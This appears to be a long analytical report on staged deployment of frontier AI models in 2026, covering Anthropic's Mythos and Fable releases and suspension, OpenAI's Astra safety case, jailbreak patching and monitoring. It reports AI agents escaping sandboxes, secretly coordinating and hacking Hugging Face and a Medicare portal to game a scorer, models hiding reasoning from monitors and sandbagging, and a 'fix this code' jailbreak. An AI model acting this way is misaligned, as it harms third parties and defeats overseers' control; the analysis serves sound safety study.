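Anthropic had selected organizations, but the people who use a model are an organization's employees and contractors, and anyone they let in. In this case the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer that approves 50 organizations therefore has to secure its own contractors and rely on the security of all 50, which gets harder as it adds organizations.

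The access became public after two weeks, which is also a long time for a model that can find serious flaws overnight. Anthropic's statement referred only to a report, so the company may have learned of the access from journalists or somewhat earlier. If it learned from journalists, the detection delay was two weeks. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks could easily miss a case like this, because harmless questions look the same whether or not the person asking them is authorized, so the developer also has to check who is using the model.

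The number of users stayed small throughout, and only the selection of users failed. If an unidentified hazard harms users at a steady rate, a handful of extra people adds little to the total harm. But Anthropic was worried about a skilled attack on important software, and one hostile person with two weeks of access might have been enough to carry one out.

### OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra

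OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

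On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met this standard and set out why it could release the model anyway. The argument in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes down to four premises:

1. Astra has Critical cyber capability, so it could do severe harm if a malicious user directed it or if it took unauthorized actions itself.
2. The general version refuses advanced cyber work, and separate filters catch requests that get past its training.
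3. The advanced cyber functions go first to a small group of alpha testers, and then to more defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue.
4. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task.

From these OpenAI inferred that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra two days later.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, though not uniform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra attacked a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version without some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official version. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened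 target. OpenAI still chose the higher rating. Rating the model too high costs the company money and inconveniences users, but rating it too low would have left out safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra had two release sequences. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". The advanced cyber functions followed a slower path through alpha testers and Daybreak Blue.

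The first stage lasted only a few days, which was too short to reveal much beyond glaring misbehavior, and it included organizations because they work on security. OpenAI relied mainly on tests and monitoring for the general version.

### What OpenAI's test results support

On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. For the jailbreak set described in the system card, which includes cybersecurity, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. However, an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of the prompts, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognize the test.

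OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its production filters, so an attacker in the real service would face more obstacles. But a refusal rate measures single attempts, and anyone planning a serious attack would make many. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. To stop persistent attackers, OpenAI has to rely on its filters and on detecting repeated attempts and restricting the account.

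The other prominent result comes from a test of unauthorized actions, which OpenAI designed after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted decoy targets, called honeypots, in the infrastructure around each task. A model could cheat by attacking a decoy instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards it has in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoys in 56 percent of tests. Astra, also tested without cyber safeguards, never did.

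This is a large improvement on a problem that had already caused harm. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such honeypots, so the model seems to have learned a more general lesson. But the company later revised the system card to stress that the test covered only two kinds of planted target and one type of task. Even in tests exactly like these, if Astra made no attempt in, say, 300 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent by the rule of three.

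In less extreme situations, Astra sometimes crossed boundaries. When it met a barrier such as an access error during ordinary office work, it looked for a way around it in 19 percent of tests, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations reported on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks. These findings don't contradict the honeypot result, but they show that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another setting.

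Monitoring is the closest thing to a generic defense in OpenAI's argument. OpenAI runs it whenever an outside user's copy of Astra uses tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action. For outside developers who connect their own software, the task ends. In the harm model, monitoring could cut the detection delay and the response time to minutes or less.

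It does so only for behavior the monitor recognizes. A user's review helps if the model has strayed from what the user wanted, but not if the user is the attacker. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI instructed it to attack the decoys and told it that a monitor could see only its written reasoning. In this version of the test, nobody told Astra to hide its reasoning, but it wrote down much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote nothing at all. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack, which is a good reason to watch a model's actions as well.

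### A tier for a known hazard

Both companies built their tiers around cyberattack, a hazard they had found and measured. As with ordinary safeguards, the developer decides which ability is dangerous and who might abuse it, then withholds the ability from those people. A generic defense is supposed to work even when the developer doesn't know these things.

Restricting one function of a model does not reduce exposure to its other hazards. If Astra had the same fault as the GPT-4o update and flattered people in a mental health crisis, Daybreak Blue would not protect them, because their conversations would not involve hacking and would take place in the general version. That version reaches millions of people, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

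If Mythos Preview had the fault, it would have harmed hardly anyone in April and May. Anthropic had withheld the whole model from general release, so any hazard in it, known or not, could reach only the partners, the few people who gained access without permission, and those affected by what these users did. Anthropic's first tier was a much stronger defense against unidentified hazards than OpenAI's, although Anthropic had set it up to deal with hacking.

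The difference lasted only until the next release, on 9 June, when Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release. It seems to have accepted less precise safeguards, since it expected them to block some legitimate work. By the autumn both companies restricted functions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model. A jailbreak that defeats the public version's safeguards therefore gives the attacker some of the capabilities meant only for vetted organizations, a risk that did not exist in April because there was no public version.

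Withholding the whole model also left little chance of seeing anything unusual, because the model got so little use. If each of the first 50 organizations had let 100 people use Mythos Preview, they would have accumulated 280,000 user-days between 7 April and 2 June, when Anthropic expanded the program. A service with 500 million users reaches that total in 48 seconds.

As in any vetted pilot, the users were also unrepresentative of the public. Security engineers scanning code don't ask a model whether to stop taking their medication, and they have no reason to try using it for fraud or blackmail. Two months without incident in Project Glasswing were decent evidence of how the model behaved on security work. For nearly everything else, Anthropic had to base its decision to release Fable 5 on its tests and its experience with earlier models. By Bishop and colleagues' calculations, even an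 incident-free stage with representative users would have added almost nothing to Anthropic's confidence, because the step from about 200 organizations to the public was so large.

A tier can also miss a hazard if a model deliberately does badly on the tests developers use to decide which abilities to restrict. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. If a later model did so without being told to, its developer would not know to restrict the hidden ability and would include it in the general release.

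Defenders of tiered release can fairly answer that having fewer users and being able to stop faster both help, whatever the hazard is. A developer that knows each customer can warn all of them on the same day, ask what they have seen, and cut off one or all of them. OpenAI had no comparable way to reach the people GPT-4o had misled. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so its staff can go back and look for a problem they did not know about at the time. But some vetted security customers, who have unusually powerful access, can keep an exemption under which Anthropic retains none of their data, so its staff cannot check their past use in this way.

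This answer is largely right about Mythos Preview in its first two months. It also applies to the small group testing Astra's advanced functions, but not to people using the general version, where OpenAI depends on monitors. Those monitors look for misuse and unauthorized actions, which do not include a friendly answer that persuades someone to do something foolish.

A more generic restriction limits the model's output. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code without talking to it. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, and a person has to approve each patch. Customers can't ask for an exploit, become attached to the model or follow its medical advice through this narrow interface, so it blocks even hazards that nobody had in mind. A bad patch could still do harm, which is why the human review matters. The drawback is that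 customers can use only one of the model's many abilities.

A developer releasing a general model could combine the methods by limiting the most dangerous functions to vetted users and giving the rest first to a small, random sample of the public for several weeks.

### Blocked work and unequal protection

Restricting cyber functions also interferes with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to security. It expected the safeguards to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic likewise expected Fable 5 to pass some legitimate security requests to a weaker model.

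Such errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. For example, if one session in 1,000 were malicious, and a filter stopped 90 percent of malicious sessions and 1 percent of legitimate ones, it would stop 900 malicious and 9,990 legitimate sessions out of a million. About eleven of every twelve sessions it stopped would be legitimate. This may be worth it if one of the 900 would have shut down a hospital, but some of the legitimate users it stopped would be defenders trying to protect hospitals.

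Vetting gives some of those defenders access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those who received access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the program covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

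Starting with large software makers makes sense because a fix from Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people who will never have access to the model. For most of the organizations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a small hospital or a town's water company may run software that no partner maintains, or may lack the staff to install updates quickly. Such organizations can already use publicly available models to find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

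Choosing who gets access first also gives AI companies power over the cybersecurity industry. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Several of the first partners sell security products, and early access could help them outdo competitors who had to wait. Selective access also lets AI companies profit from a model they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. A developer can be sincere about the restriction and still have a financial reason to admit customers who pay well, not only those who most need protection.

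Access can also end suddenly. Mythos 5 became temporarily unavailable after a U.S. government order that also covered Fable 5, and defenders who had built their work around Mythos 5 had to manage without it.

By October Anthropic had a more regular process, in which security teams could apply for three levels of access. It had suggested at the start that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run large security projects. Such a body could also decide who gets access, or at least hear appeals, which would make those decisions somewhat more independent of the developer's sales. It could also collect reports of faults, since an organization that lobbied for months to get a model may hesitate to criticize it to the company that can take it away. When the first stage has few users, the developer needs to hear every complaint.

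## Claude Fable 5: withdrawing and patching a model in service

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic shut it off for everyone to comply with a U.S. government order. The model returned 19 days later with an additional filter. Because Anthropic controlled the model throughout, the episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a served model and how much longer restoring a repaired one can take. It is a poor test of staged deployment because Anthropic had expanded access from selected organizations to what it called "hundreds of millions of people" in a single step.

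### How long the withdrawal took

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the version for vetted organizations in Project Glasswing. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary.

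On Friday 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic take both models down, then issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison measured when access ended by running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and he published the log (Willison, 2026). The last answered greeting went out at 9:57 pm Eastern time, and the next one failed at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive.

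The length of the response depends on the starting point. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two earlier ones.

| Event | Eastern time | Time until access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reports the bypass to officials | Thursday evening | About a day |
| Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Friday, 1 pm | 9 hours |
| Anthropic receives the written directive | Friday, 5:21 pm | 4 hours 38 minutes |

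If 200 million people had access, the last of these delays would add about 39 million user-days of exposure, and a full day's delay would add 200 million.

None of these figures measures how long the engineering took. Anthropic's leaders kept arguing with officials after learning that the order was coming, so the shutdown itself may have taken only minutes. Anthropic only had to refuse requests, whereas OpenAI spent a day gradually replacing GPT-4o. One customer's log is not proof that everyone lost access in the same minute, but press accounts also put the shutdown at about 10 pm.

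Officials had already spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and kept the model running. Whether or not Anthropic was right, most of the delay came from disagreement about the danger. Such disagreement can delay a withdrawal by a day even when the developer can stop its model in minutes.

### Why everyone lost access

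The directive covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

A developer can cut off some users and not others only if it can tell them apart. Anthropic could already block requests about hacking while allowing requests about cooking, because it sees every request, but it doesn't know its users' nationalities. Even the vetted users of Mythos 5 lost access, because Anthropic had approved their organizations and the order applied to individuals.

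Access also returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of U.S. organizations that Anthropic could identify. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, and access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft returned soon afterward, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

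The same difficulty would arise with other hazards. Suppose a developer discovered that a model was dangerous for people with a history of psychosis. It would want to withdraw the model from only those people, but it wouldn't know who they are. Unless it could recognize the dangerous conversations, it would have to either withdraw the model from everyone or leave it available to those at risk.

Developers could make their stops more selective by collecting more information about users, but this would reduce users' privacy. Even that might not be enough when customers build the model into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee might reach the model indirectly, through a sales tool or an automated workflow. The company that holds the account may not know about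 this, and Anthropic is even less likely to.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complained to Reuters that the order stopped Canadian and British staff from doing research and development. Locking out some of the people who understand the model best may delay the repair. An emergency order could avoid this by exempting a secured copy for the team investigating the fault.

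### Falling back to another model

Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone chatting with Claude could switch in seconds, but software that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed it or its backup took over.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for connections to Fable 5, including aliases and routing rules that might lead to the model without naming it. It also advised them to check, before switching to another model, whether customer contracts, data restrictions or industry rules required a review. A small firm might be able to switch by changing one line of code, but a bank may have to validate the replacement before using it.

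The withdrawal would probably have burdened customers much more a year later. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it as people had on GPT-4o. This is a practical reason to examine a new model most closely in its first days, when withdrawing it disrupts customers least.

Anthropic had also built a partial fallback into Fable 5 from the start. When a filter blocked a request, the system could pass that request to Opus 4.8 without affecting the rest of the service. The filter was sometimes far too cautious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch on the day after launch.

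### The dispute over the bypass

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and Willison (2026) quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it all for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

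In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on a broader fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. White House adviser David Sacks said officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated.

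Officials had some reason for concern. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and if a simple rewording could get past them, a foreign intelligence service with time and skilled staff might get further. A government that put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, would not wait for evidence of harm before acting.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used any of them. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over bypasses this narrow, developers could hardly release new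 ones.

Anthropic's published comparison covered only the flaws in the report, so it is strong evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained but weaker evidence of what their technique could have obtained. Known and planted flaws may be so easy to find that they don't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. To find out whether "fix this code" also unlocked abilities that only Mythos-class models have, someone would have to try the prompt on code whose flaws weaker models can't find.

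Still, the public evidence favors Anthropic's reading of the bypass. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, though many also wanted to use the models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

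The government may have had other evidence or motives. Fortune (2026) cites reports of concern about unauthorized Chinese access, and Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before the release. But the Commerce Department published no technical case for the order, and Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed it. The power behind the order came from export law, unlike the EU's powers to have a model withdrawn, and experts told Reuters that export rules do not normally cover remote access to a model.

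### A warning from outside

Before the launch, Anthropic, the U.S. government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers reported a narrower bypass within three days of release. This supports the argument that deployment exposes a model to new people who try things the testers did not. The warning also depended on who found the bypass first, since a criminal would have kept it secret.

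The warning came before any known harm, so the detection delay was effectively zero. But Amazon had the staff to look for a bypass and a chief executive who was already on the phone with the White House. A lone researcher with a more serious finding might have waited days for someone to read their email. Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks.

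Anthropic has also been extending its monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use since June, that asks Claude after each response whether the conversation looks harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, it caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that the system revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

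Because the system also writes a sentence explaining each assessment, it might help staff notice a kind of misuse that nobody had listed. The percentages can't show how well it does this, because they measure agreement with another classifier and leave out any harm that both systems miss. A prompt that gets Claude to treat a task as harmless may also get it to rate the conversation as harmless.

### A patch for one technique

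To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in the Amazon report. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can block them. Anthropic reported that the new one stops the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

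In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in the Amazon report. The patch therefore redirects the request to another model that can do the task. If the tests are right, the patch made little difference to what an attacker could get from the reported technique, though it may have blocked a way to get something worse.

The 99 percent figure also applies only to the technique Anthropic knew about. That technique reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused, and someone could presumably find another rewording. Moussouris argued that no filter could block this class of requests completely, because a model has to find a security flaw before it can fix it. Blocking every request of this kind would make Fable 5 worse at repairing code, one of the main things programmers want from it. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, eventually including universal ones.

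Anthropic argues that most bypasses won't reach anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what it calls a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets a user into the margin but not past it, and Anthropic says the Amazon bypass was of this kind. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin annoys more legitimate users, which increases the commercial pressure to shrink it.

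Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks. In July Moussouris criticized "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic then narrowed the filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports about 85 percent fewer switches to a weaker model on biology requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, with the successor released in September, partly because Fable 5.1 allowed people to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Less than three months after the suspension, the public could openly ask for much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

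### The Rapid Response experiment

Researchers can measure how far a patch extends beyond the attacks that prompted it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did so on older models in *Rapid Response*. They did not expect developers to soon build a model that resists every jailbreak, so they asked how well a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing one or a few examples.

The researchers tested six known jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading the model toward a forbidden topic over several turns. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. For each strategy, the researchers showed the defense a few successful attacks. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the defense learned from both the original attacks and the imitations.

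The researchers compared five defenses. Some searched for telltale patterns of text, and the most successful one retrained the filter on the imitations and on harmless requests. The researchers then tested the defenses against new attacks of the same kind and against variants not included in the examples given to the defense. For the cipher strategy, for instance, those examples used a Caesar cipher or numerical codes for letters, and the variant used Morse code.

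Retraining the filter after one example of each strategy cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent, and that of the unseen variants by 93.6 percent. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12 percent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

The retrained filter reduced the attack success rate to 0.4 percent of its original level against the same kind of attack, but only to 6.4 percent against variants. This gap matters for the Fable 5 patch because a developer that tests a patch only on the reported technique will overestimate its protection. Real attackers may do better than these variants, which the researchers chose beforehand. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the defense adapts might design attacks around it.

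The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognize a jailbroken answer after sending it, and it used a language model as the judge. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can do substantial harm, and they expect it to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges. Rapid response would also not help with an unidentified hazard until someone had recognized at least one answer as harmful.

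Researchers have since tried to spot new attacks sooner. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats any input unlike its training data as suspicious and learns from it. An existing filter stopped as few as 12 percent of the types of attack missing from its training data. AdaptiveGuard recognized 96 percent of unfamiliar attacks as unfamiliar and blocked them all after a median of two updates. It lost some accuracy on familiar material, scoring 85 percent on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter continuously against an attacker that keeps changing its methods. The filter caught an average of 95 percent of unsafe content across nine benchmarks.

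These results suggest that rapid patching is worthwhile against known kinds of misuse, but they give no reason to think one round is enough.

### Deciding in advance when to act

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

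| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers, even experts, can do far more than with the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In the draft, Anthropic allows assessors to raise the resulting level but never to lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down a finding after scoring it, although the company can still assign scores that are too low.

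If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the bypass would probably have received that rating. The scale thus incorporates the company's side of the June dispute. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* noted that it was awkward for a company to draft such rules just after its own suspension.

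Capability gain also depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. This scoring makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a misleading measure of total risk. Once several companies offer the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in any one company's model scores close to zero, however much harm people do with it.

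Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten the wait before someone reads a report. Confirmation could then become the slow step, as it was in June. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by that point a fast response can only limit the damage.

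A rule for handling disputed reports before they are confirmed would help. Anthropic can adjust the safety margin and already has a fallback model, so during an investigation it could widen the margin and send every request that resembles the reported one to Opus 4.8. For the Amazon bypass, this might have meant sending most requests to fix code to the weaker model for a few days. Programmers would have complained, but they would have kept the rest of Fable 5, and the argument about severity could have continued while the suspected bypass was blocked.

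## Unauthorized actions by AI agents before release and before detection

Long before a model's public release, its developer trains it, tests it and often lets employees use it, and in each of these settings the model may act on real computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so staged deployment in the usual sense could not have limited the harm.

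### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet.

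Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents made contact through a message board that one agent had set up without permission. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The three researchers are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

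Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to detect it. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer never ran the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their results.

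About 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some noted in their reasoning that they had no authority to do this but continued. A few refused, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined.

OpenAI did not stop this attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and removed what was left of it. It announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

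Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside their network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It could have stopped its agents at any time, but it didn't learn that they had attacked Hugging Face until after the attack had died down.

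### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's observations did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
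| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes, and resumed testing on 7 July |

The hazard therefore appeared early and monitoring picked it up, but staff did not recognize it. They treated the July outage as a security fault in one service, repaired it and restarted the tests. The repair happened to erase the agents' message board, and on 8 July an agent built a new one. Like Anthropic's filter for the Amazon technique, the repair closed one route without removing the tendency that had led to it. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood what the agents were doing, they would have had two weeks to prevent the attack.

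OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after it knew about the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the test continue.

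Under a new rule, responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, by contrast, uncertainty allowed the test to continue.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues looked at a little earlier material, but they did not assess the company's response, safeguards or planned repairs. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is probably reliable because it embarrasses the company, but its estimate of how well its monitors would have worked needs independent testing.

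### The Medicare portal and similar incidents

The agents at Hugging Face had been told to hack something, but in June another internal OpenAI model broke into a government website while working on an ordinary research question about public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in San Francisco), the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate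 statistics, but no patient records.

The Australian government's systems missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and 29 days later OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message after a day and a half. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

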